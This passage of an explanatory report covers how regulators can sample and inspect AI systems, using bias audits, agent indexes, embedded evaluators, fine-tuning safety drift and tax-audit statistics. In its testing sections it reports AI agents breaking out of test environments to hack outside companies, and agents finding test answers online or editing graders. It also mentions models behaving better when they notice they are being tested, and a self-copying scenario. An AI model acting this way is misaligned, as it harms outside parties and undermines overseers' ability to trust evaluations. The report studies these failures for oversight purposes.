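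A better method uses only the inspected systems, which gives a rate of 20% for both groups (20 of 100 and 1 of 5). However, five agencies are too few for a reliable estimate. The method also fails if inspectors picked firms for reasons not in the data, such as a tip from a former employee. Some kinds of system may have no inspections at all, which is the overlap problem again. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if experts all make the same decision about an obvious case, nobody learns how the alternative would have turned out. For example, if every inspector assumes that scheduling software is harmless and never inspects it, the regulator will have no results for it.

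*Beyond Ads* (2021) warns that algorithms for planning environmental inspections could keep sending inspectors to the same facilities, much as predictive policing software can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods even when crime is random.

Past inspection results can help predict some problems at restaurants but miss others. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) tested a risk score based on restaurants' inspection histories, using 9,505 inspections in Santa Clara County, California. With enough inspectors for 30% of the usual visits, using the score to schedule them would have found major violations 69 days sooner than visiting restaurants in chronological order. But the score predicted none of the eight closures related to vermin. An alert based on customers' online reviews flagged seven of them, an average of 117 days in advance. Eight closures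 are too few to measure either method precisely, but the result suggests that regulators should add information from outside their own inspections. Reviews also miss problems, since an alert based on them will rarely flag a restaurant whose customers don't post online.

Chicago reduces the risk of a feedback loop by using its score only to decide which restaurants to inspect first. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) explains that inspectors still visit all of them. The paper also warns against judging such tools by how often an inspection finds a violation. A tool called FINDER looked better than Chicago's score by that measure, but FINDER had led to inspections of only 132 establishments, compared with 9,495 routine inspections over the same period. An AI regulator usually can't inspect every system, but it could reserve some inspections for systems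 picked at random, as some tax authorities do with audits.

### New York's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

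That autumn, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for these documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers also asked employers about anything the students might have missed. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The 391 employers included some that a pilot study had already found publishing audits, so 5% is probably too high for employers of this kind.

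The results don't show that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might think that its tool isn't covered or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have withheld the audit, notified applicants by email, or put the documents somewhere hard to find.

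The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 wrote that the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The city could have avoided much of this uncertainty by requiring every employer to file a short statement, even if only to confirm that it used no such tool. Failing to file would then have been a breach, and the statements would have provided a list of employers to sample from.

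The published audits are also a poor guide to the unpublished ones. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Although the law sets no minimum ratio, employers have a reason to withhold a low one, because it could help a rejected applicant sue.

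The published results could be very misleading if employers are more likely to publish good audits than bad ones. Suppose employers audit 200 tools, half of which have a ratio below 0.8, and publish 40% of the good results but only 1% of the bad ones. The public would see 40 good audits and one bad one, about the same proportion as in New York.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 audits that companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. One company could account for several of these, so the figure doesn't give the share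 of companies in breach. But the difference between the two reviews shows that a system can pass an inspection because the inspector missed something. A risk score trained on the city's results would have been based on a problem rate of about 3%. Neither review provides evidence about employers that posted no audits.

The city mostly waited for complaints, but applicants faced obstacles to making them. An applicant first had to find out that an employer used such a tool, which even trained students struggled to do. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. A lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were following the law.

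The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has also received more money and staff and become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. If it now examines hiring tools more closely, it will probably find more violations, even if employers' compliance has improved.

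## Do safety tests of leading AI models hold for models nobody tested?

In a safety test, a tester gives a model prompts or tasks and counts how often the model does something harmful, such as helping with a cyberattack. The best-known tests cover a few models from a few large companies. Regulators and customers also have to judge other models, including altered copies of the tested ones and products built on them.

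### Who gets tested, and who decides?

An *AI agent* is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered information on 30 agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found documented safety testing by outsiders for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found no information about outside testing for 23 agents, and the developers of 25 disclosed no results from their own safety tests.

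The index relies on public documents and developers' replies, and only four developers commented substantively. Developers of some of the 23 agents may have commissioned tests and kept them private, as some New York employers did with their bias audits, but outsiders can't learn anything from private tests.

The 30 agents are also hand-picked. Staufer and colleagues chose them from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that were open to the public and had either a large following or a prominent developer. A company could qualify by being worth at least $1 billion. Smaller developers probably have less money for outside testing, so the share with documented tests could be even lower among agents in general. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found reports of external safety evaluations for six of 67 agents in an earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index*. That is about the same share,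 but the two editions used different criteria, so they don't show a trend.

Developers disclosed very little about some of the agents that act most independently. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, carries out a task without stopping for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside test of it, although security researchers had shown that a malicious web page could give it commands.

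Developers mostly decide who tests their models and when. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page includes one example, a July 2026 check of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had agreed to take part.

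In autumn 2026, some testers moved into the companies' offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their reports. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

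OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which brought in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work is narrower:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- A Transluce team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

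OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. It also set out in advance what it wanted assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers of its report should be able to tell what it couldn't examine.

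OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees. But he praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

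Even with full access, assessors would learn more about only two companies. An assessor who reads internal messages and watches a model during training can find faults that no outside test would reveal. But this doesn't measure how developers differ, and neither does asking a single chatbot more questions.

### From a model to its modified versions

Some developers publish the files that make up a model, so anyone can download and change it. People often change models by *fine-tuning* them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical texts and assume that the original model's safety test results still apply.

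Safety test results may not hold for untested models. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse, even if the training examples contain nothing harmful. Researchers have found this in several families of models.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) measured the change in safety in models that other people had modified and shared on Hugging Face. Their main study covers 14 small models: two originals that already follow instructions and 12 related versions. The safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model didn't comply with, averaged over five sets of test prompts.

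| Family | Versions compared with the original | Average change in safety score | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | −4.9 points | −17.5 | +6.2 |
| Qwen | 4 | +0.7 points | −13.5 | +18.5 |

The Llama average includes the raw model from before its developer trained it to follow instructions, which isn't really a modified version and had the largest fall. The other seven models lost an average of 3.1 points. Even if those seven were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 5.6 points either way, so the data would be compatible with no average loss.

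Han and Takahashi did not choose the 12 versions at random. They began with about 2,700 models derived from four originals, cut the list to about 1,300 with a keyword filter, and used a language model to score each one's documentation. They then picked a varied set from the best-documented models, including some that people had deliberately made unsafe. Developers who document their models carefully might also train them carefully, which would make the sample look too safe. Including the deliberately unsafe models would have the opposite effect, and nobody can tell from the 12 versions which effect is larger.

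The spread is more informative than the average because it shows that a modified version can be much less safe than its original, or safer. An auditor can't tell which from the original's score, and couldn't correct that score just by asking what the version was for. A Llama version called "Abliterated", a common label for models whose refusals someone has tried to remove, lost only 1.9 points, while a Qwen version for programmers lost 13.5.

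A safety fix developed on an original model may carry over to modified versions better than the original's test score does. Han and Takahashi used each original to make a small patch that strengthens refusals, then applied it to the modified versions without further training. On the Llama models, the patch raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it, with little change in general ability or in refusals of harmless requests. The Qwen models also became safer but lost more usefulness. Anyone who applies the patch to another version would still need to test the result.

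### From one developer to another

In 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google did too, according to the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

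The same kind of failure happened at four companies with different models and staff, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one of them. This is enough to justify requiring anyone who tests a model's hacking ability to first check that the test environment is closed. The requirement matters most for capable models, since a weaker one might not be able to break into anything.

Like other incident records, the disclosures don't show how often such failures happen. A developer that doesn't test hacking ability will have no such incidents to report, even if its models are no safer.

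We can't calculate a rate from the number of agents involved either. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 of them (58%) had joined in. Because the agents shared information, the 700 are part of one event rather than 700 separate pieces of evidence, so we can't infer that an agent working alone would have a 58% chance of attacking an outside system.

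The attack also shows a limit of testing only finished products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it is one of the organisations companies would hire for the extra work. Its point about timing still holds, because a test shortly before release can't prevent harm a model does during development.

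### From the test to everyday use

A model can also behave differently in a test than in use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Predicting how real agents will behave from the answers requires two assumptions. *Scaffold-generalisation* is the assumption that the answers match what the model does once it has a *scaffold*, the software that supplies it with information and turns its output into actions. *Situation-generalisation* is the assumption that the model behaves consistently enough across real situations for a tester to predict its behaviour in one from its behaviour in another.

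Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption. In one of their examples, testers tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent in that position would have to notice the news in one email among lunch plans, office chat and policy documents, and work out what it meant. It would then have many possible actions to choose from, not a yes-or-no question to answer. It would also see the results of each action before choosing the next, and might reason for much longer. A good answer to the short question is therefore weak evidence of what the agent would do.

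They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. A model in an agent has the same parameters as the model that answered the questions, so some consistency between the two would not be surprising. Researchers have to measure how much there is by giving the same model both the questionnaire and a realistic task.

Testing the whole agent removes the need to generalise across scaffolds, but not across situations. A model may notice that it is in a test and behave better than usual, a problem that Apollo Research also raises. Test prompts can also be unlike the requests people make. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests. The test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. The difference is partly intentional,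 since testers are trying to imitate attackers. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with. But the mismatch means that a low failure rate on the test prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in use, unless someone can justify a link between the two.

A pass-or-fail score can hide other problems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which agents found the answers to a test online or changed the code that graded them. In other cases, a capable agent failed because a tool was missing or the task was badly written. An agent can also do something dangerous while completing a task correctly. They recommend reading the agent's *logs*, the step-by-step records of what it saw and did. Evaluators can use logs to check whether an agent passed for the right reason, and so whether it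 might pass again elsewhere, but not to find out what it would do in a situation that the test left out.

### What is a clean result worth?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether one model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of harmful requests or only to 0.05%. Over a million such requests, that is the difference between 1,000 harmful answers and 500. The tester puts 520 harmful requests to the model, and it refuses them all.

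If each request has the same chance p of producing a harmful answer, and the answers are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^520

P(one failure) = 520 × p × (1 − p)^519

| Result | Chance if the rate is 0.1% | Chance if the rate is 0.05% | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| One failure | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 |

The tester should multiply the odds that the higher rate is the true one by the number in the last column. A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely should give the higher rate a probability of 44% after a clean result and 61% after one failure. Neither result is strong evidence, and the clean result is the weaker because a model with the higher rate would still pass more often than not. To cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of their initial value, the tester would need about 4,600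 requests without a failure.

A clean result is much more informative about common faults than about rare ones. Kaur shows that if the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, seeing no failures in 520 requests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07. Even exactly one failure would favour the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. Safety tests of this size are therefore useful for faults that affect one request in a hundred, but nearly useless for showing that a one-in-100,000 fault is absent.

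The calculation depends on the answers being independent, which they often aren't. Testers tend to write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 520 requests came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much information as about 274 independent requests. The clean result would then multiply the odds by roughly 0.87.

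Skilled testers who adapt their approach to the model's answers can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break an unsafe model's defences 90% of the time and a safe one's 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Getting the same result with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them. But if the team would also break a safe model's defences 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. To know which kind of team it has hired, a company must also try the team on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

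All these figures concern one model, and they apply to a second only if there is reason to think the two have similar failure rates. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a fine-tuned version kept the original's failure rate, and knows nothing else about that version. For the original, the clean result lowered the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. For the fine-tuned version, the same result would lower it only to 47%.

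### Do a few leading models cover most of the risk?

One could argue that testers are right to concentrate on a few models, because most people use products built on them. Almost all of the 30 agents in the index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues note that this could simplify evaluation, since testers need to understand only a handful of models. If testers find a serious fault in one, they have good reason to check every product that uses it.

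However, the index covers agents chosen for their prominence, so it can't show which models most AI products use. Two agents that share a model can also differ in safety, because their behaviour depends on their tools, memory and instructions as well. A model that sometimes misreads an invoice does little harm in a product that drafts emails but could do a lot in one that makes payments. Only four of the 30 agents had a safety report about the agent itself.

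The defender could also argue that the worst harms require the most capable models. If the strongest model can't plan a major cyberattack even with expert help, weaker models probably can't either. This makes the strongest model a critical case, and we can learn a lot about untested models from a thorough test of it. A weaker model could be an exception if someone trained it to be unusually good at one dangerous task.

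This reasoning applies to what models can do, but not to what they tend to do. A leading model may refuse to write a fraudulent email that it could make convincing, while a less capable model complies. Developers of leading models usually spend more on safeguards, and users can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model. Small, modified and little-known models may therefore differ from the tested ones in the traits that determine how often they cause harm. Reweighting the results from leading models can't correct for this if testers have studied none of these other kinds, because the sample then contains no models like them to weight more heavily.

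How much untested models matter depends on how often they fail as well as how much they are used. Suppose the tested models handle 90% of all requests and give a harmful answer to 0.1% of them, while the untested models handle 10% and give a harmful answer to 2%. Out of a million requests, the tested models would give 900 harmful answers and the untested ones 2,000, more than two-thirds of the total. If the untested models' failure rate were 0.2%, they would give 200, less than a fifth of the total.

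The case for focusing on leading models is therefore strong for harms that only the most capable models could cause. It is much weaker for harms such as fraud, harassment and bad medical advice, which don't require exceptional ability. For those harms, a regulator would need to know how much people use the untested models and how often those models fail, and tests of the leading models don't measure either.

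## How should cases be chosen so that their lessons apply more widely?

An overseer who can test only a few systems learns most about the others by choosing those few at random from a list. In the market of 1,000 systems, the regulator would have a computer pick 100 at random and inspect only those. If every inspection went ahead, the failure rate among the 100 would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true 34%. The regulator wouldn't need to know which traits matter, because firms with unmotivated managers would have the same chance of selection as everyone else.

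The regulator should keep the list and the computer code so that outsiders can check the draw. Firms may suspect that somebody picked them on purpose, as happened with US tax audits. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a review by the inspector general for US tax administration, describes a media report that some supposedly random audits may not have been selected at random.

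Refusals weaken a random draw, but it often still narrows the possible failure rate more than a sample of volunteers does. Suppose 30 of the 100 firms refuse and 24 of the other 70 firms' systems fail. The failure rate among all 100 is then between 24% and 54%, depending on how many of the 30 untested systems would have failed. That range is 30 points wide, compared with 86 points for the whole market when the regulator had only volunteers.

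A sandbox with more eligible applicants than places could also select participants by lottery. The applicants who weren't selected would then be a fair comparison group, although the comparison would still leave out firms that never applied.

### Drawing from groups

A small random draw can miss an important kind of system. With ten inspections, there is about an 11% chance that none of the firms has compliance staff. *Stratified sampling* prevents this. The regulator divides the list into groups, or strata, by a trait it thinks affects the result, then draws at random within each group. It could draw two firms with compliance staff and eight without, to match their shares of the market.

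Stratifying by compliance staff barely improves the estimate of the overall failure rate. With 100 inspections, it reduces the typical error from 4.7 percentage points to 4.6. Stratifying is more useful for studying effects that differ between the groups, as the effect of the outside test did in the earlier example. A regulator that wants to measure the effect in each group well can draw 50 firms from each, then weight the results by the groups' true shares to get an overall estimate.

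The number of groups grows quickly as traits are added. Four yes-or-no traits make 16 groups, which is too many for ten inspections to cover. Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician who works on education trials, proposed using cluster analysis, which sorts sites into a few groups whose members are similar on many traits at once. Researchers then choose sites from each group so that the sample has the same mix of groups as the population. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) explains that the result is unbiased if the effect is the same throughout each group. Otherwise, the bias depends on how much the effect varies within the groups.

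Researchers can also aim for this kind of balance without drawing at random. *A Design-Based Approach to Improve External Validity in Welfare Policy Evaluations* (2016) considers how to do this in a welfare policy trial where many sites refuse to take part. An AI regulator could sort the 1,000 firms into five groups by size, industry, supplier and compliance staff. It would first approach the firms closest to their group's average and, if one refused, ask the next closest.

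In the simulations of school trials mentioned earlier, balanced selection produced less bias than ordinary purposive selection. But like reweighting, it corrects only for recorded traits, so the sample could still contain too many motivated managers.

### Preparing for a difference in a known direction

Sometimes overseers know that the systems they can study differ from the ones they care about, and roughly how. A regulator limited to volunteers can be fairly sure that other firms are less careful. Bouyamourn has developed a way to choose sites with such a difference in mind:

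1. The researcher names the direction of the difference, such as poorer schools, and the largest plausible size.
2. A computer generates many possible target populations that differ in that direction by various amounts.
3. It picks a set of sites and finds the population that this set represents worst.
4. It picks a new set that does as well as possible against the worst populations found so far, and repeats the search until it can't make the worst case noticeably better.

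To judge how well a set represents a population, the method uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least average change in traits needed to turn one group into the other. If L is the most that the effect can change for each unit of change in the traits, then

average squared error ≤ L² × (distance in recorded traits + distance in unrecorded traits)² + error from chance within the sites

The researcher can reduce only the distance in recorded traits by choosing sites.

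Bouyamourn tested the method on data from 75 schools in the Tennessee class-size trial, using each method to choose from 40 schools and estimate the effect of smaller classes in the other 35, which a simulation had made more disadvantaged. The table gives the average error in test-score points for four of the six methods, and the difference in disadvantage in standard deviations.

| Method | No difference | 1 | 2 | 3 |
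|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.63 | 4.18 | 7.30 | 9.12 |
| Stratified | 2.58 | 1.75 | 4.15 | 6.11 |
| Tipton's | 2.38 | 1.38 | 4.31 | 6.42 |
| Directional | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.21 | 2.61 |

The directional method had a big advantage because the simulation supplied the true direction of the difference. Bouyamourn acknowledges that this is unrealistic and that the method needs further tests in which the supplied direction is wrong.

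A second test, based on a microcredit trial in Morocco, showed that choosing sites carefully can reduce the error from studying the wrong places and still leave the answer badly wrong. The chosen sites were six pairs of villages. When business prospects in the target villages were one standard deviation worse, the directional method was off by 2,181 dirhams a year. This was the smallest error of any method, but it exceeded the trial's estimated profit gain of 2,006 dirhams. Random selection was off by 2,643 dirhams and Tipton's method by 4,506.

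An AI regulator could use the basic idea without the algorithm. If it has room for ten of the 140 volunteer firms, it could take most of them from the 40 without compliance staff, which look more like the rest of the market. It can't select for motivation directly, but it could favour firms that volunteered only after a third reminder, guessing that they resemble the firms that never replied.

### How tax authorities combine suspicion and chance

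Enforcement agencies have good reason not to choose every case at random, since they also want to catch offenders. Most audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, target returns that look wrong. Under its National Research Program, the IRS also audits a stratified random sample of returns, which it uses to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to improve the formula that picks suspicious returns.

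The IRS's random sample of tax returns has shrunk considerably. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reports samples of 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007 to 2015, and only 3,400 for 2016. The IRS blamed declining resources. For 2021, it selected 1,500 returns at random from groups that covered the whole population, plus 2,500 that a model predicted would need large corrections. The newer samples have included fewer than 500 returns a year that claim a tax credit for low earners, down from more than 2,500, so estimates for that group are now less certain.

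Random selection also doesn't help auditors see what is hidden. The IRS estimates how much its auditors miss, which raises its figure for the tax individuals fail to report each year from $145 billion to $278 billion. An AI regulator would need a similar check, such as a second team that repeats some inspections, as New York State's auditors did with New York City's review of bias audits.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could serve both aims. They used tax returns that the IRS had randomly audited from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they already knew what an audit of each return would find. Each method could "audit" 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year and had to estimate the average unreported tax.

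| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias of estimate | Spread of estimate | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, some at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Higher chance for higher predicted amounts | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The last row shows Henderson and colleagues' own method, which gives every tax return some chance of selection and suspicious returns a higher chance. Each result is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a 1-in-50 chance counts 50 times. This removes the bias in principle, and the method still recovered more than three times as much tax as random audits.

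Its estimates varied widely, though. Their typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with about 19% for selecting the highest amounts and 10% for adding some random audits to that approach. The last two figures are lower because those methods used a model to predict the result for every unaudited return. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates unacceptable for many public purposes if they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. Chance errors tend to cancel out over repeated estimates, but a bias can persist for years.

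An AI regulator has even more reason than the IRS to rely on random cases. The IRS model could use 500 facts about each return and thousands of earlier audits. A regulator without a list of AI systems has nothing comparable to train a model on.

### How to split 100 inspections

Suppose the regulator can afford 100 inspections in the market of 1,000 systems. It has complaints about 203 systems, 170 of which are faulty. Nobody has complained about the other 797, but 170 of those are faulty too. The regulator doesn't know these numbers of faulty systems. It draws some systems at random from each group and calculates

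overall failure rate = 0.203 × rate among systems with complaints + 0.797 × rate among the others

The table shows what it can expect from different splits.

| Systems with complaints | Other systems | Faulty systems found | Typical error of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 84 | No estimate |
| 90 | 10 | 78 | 10.4 points |
| 80 | 20 | 71 | 7.3 points |
| 70 | 30 | 65 | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 50 | 53 | 4.7 points |
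| 20 | 80 | 34 | 4.0 points |

An even split gives as accurate an estimate as inspecting 100 systems drawn from the whole list, and finds 53 faulty systems instead of 34. Moving the first ten inspections away from complaints finds about six fewer faulty systems but gives the regulator its first estimate for the whole market. Each further ten moved reduces the number of faulty systems found by about as much, but improves the estimate's accuracy less.

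The best split depends on the decision. If the regulator only needs to know whether more than 15% of systems fail, 30 inspections of systems without complaints would usually be enough. Even 100 inspections would be too few to tell a failure rate of 34% from one of 30%.

Inspecting systems that have drawn no complaints also shows how well complaints identify faulty systems. If 11 out of 50 such systems were faulty, the regulator would estimate that about 175 faulty systems had drawn no complaint, around half of all faulty systems. It could not learn this by visiting only firms with complaints.

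This calculation requires inspectors to choose firms at random from the group with complaints. If they instead visit the firms with the most complaints, they will probably find more faults, but those visits can't count towards the estimate. The regulator would then need a separate random sample of the whole market, which would have a typical error of 6.7 points with 50 inspections.

### When the cases are already chosen

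Overseers often have to work with cases that came from a pilot or a scandal. They can't make these cases representative afterwards, but they can help others judge how far the lessons apply. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains several rules for experiments on people that also make sense for a sample of firms or systems.

Researchers should report how many participants they screened, enrolled and analysed, and why they excluded anyone. The regulator that tested six chatbots would therefore publish how many companies it invited and what reasons the others gave for declining. If most said they were too busy, that would be less worrying than if most said their lawyers had advised against it.

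Researchers should also compare their sample with the target population. If five of the six companies studied had compliance staff, compared with one in five across the market, readers could see that the sample was unrepresentative. Reweighting might correct for this, but the one company without compliance staff would then have to represent 80% of the market.

A more demanding check is to predict results for new systems before testing them, as Allcott did with the later energy trials. The regulator could use the results from its six chatbots to predict how much the filter would cut wrong answers at five other companies, write down a range for each, and then run the tests. If most of the results fell outside the ranges, it should not apply the finding to 400 companies. The five should be drawn at random if possible, because more volunteers might confirm the prediction only because they resemble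 the original ones.

If none of this is possible, the regulator can still publish the failure rate among volunteers alongside the widest range its data allow, such as the 2.6% to 88.6% calculated earlier. It should also state the limits of the finding in the same sentence as the result. Following the pattern in *Principles and Guidelines*, it might write that wrong answers about refunds halved at six volunteer companies after they installed the filter, and that applying this to other companies or topics would require more evidence.

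Reports of AI model tests often omit even the basic information a reader needs to judge how widely the results apply. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a standard record for each result, covering what the test measures, how the tester ran it and who reported it. They built a tool that fills in what it can of this record from public sources, and applied it to about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure.

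Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases. A second tester may therefore get a different score for the same model on the same test.

The cards would make it easier to see which models nobody has tested, but they wouldn't supply the missing results. The 5,816 models are also hand-picked, because somebody chose to test each one and publish the score. Hugging Face alone lists more than three million models.

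### Cost, rare harms and missing lists

Random inspections waste effort on systems that work well. In Henderson and colleagues' data, more than half of the random tax audits changed nothing, and each would have taken up an honest taxpayer's time. A regulator can limit the burden by giving a short test to every system it selects at random and fully inspecting those that do badly. It also needs to fully inspect a few of the others to learn what the short test misses.

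Inspecting a random sample of companies can cost less than imposing a bad rule. If a filter costs each of 400 companies £10,000, requiring all of them to use it costs £4 million. Thirty random inspections at £20,000 each would cost £600,000, and could show that most of the companies don't need the filter.

Random inspections do not work well for finding rare, severe dangers. If one system in 1,000 could cause a disaster, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Complaints, incident reports and whistleblowers are much better ways to find such systems. If only a few models are capable of the harm, the regulator should test all of them. A random sample can still measure common weaknesses that make a disaster more likely, such as having nobody on duty who can switch the system off.

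A regulator can draw a random sample of AI systems even without a complete list of them. It could pick 200 organisations at random from a business register, require each to list the AI systems it uses, and pick one system at random from each list. A system in an organisation that uses ten is a tenth as likely to be picked as one in an organisation that uses one, so its result should count ten times as much. Some organisations will forget systems or not recognise them as AI, but asking 200 organisations to search their records is still far easier than keeping a complete national register.

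### Firms that prepare for the inspector

A firm that knows an inspection is coming may improve its system just for that day. Where possible, the regulator can test the product as an ordinary customer would. It can also ask for logs from the months before the firm learned of the inspection. Logs are harder to tidy up than a live system, although a firm could withhold the worst ones.

The regulator can measure how much preparation affects inspection results by giving notice to a randomly chosen half of the firms. If 20% of the systems fail with notice and 34% without, announced inspections miss about two-fifths of the failing systems. The regulator could then use that figure to interpret inspections that have to be announced, at least for similar firms.

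### Who can inspect a system that didn't volunteer?

These designs achieve little if firms can refuse to take part. In the EU, the AI Office can already order on-site inspections under the amended AI Act. The EU's market surveillance regulation, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, lets national authorities inspect without notice and buy products under a cover identity. The General Data Protection Regulation lets data-protection authorities audit organisations that process personal data, including with AI.

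These powers don't amount to a programme of random inspections. The market surveillance regulation requires authorities to concentrate on risk, which favours inspecting suspicious cases, although it doesn't obviously rule out choosing some cases at random. Inspectors will also have little to check high-risk systems against until the postponed rules start to apply.

American law relies more on what companies disclose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules for the most advanced models, centred on companies adopting and publishing safety frameworks. California's law on such models follows this approach and also requires companies to report serious incidents, but it doesn't set up regular government inspections. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere.

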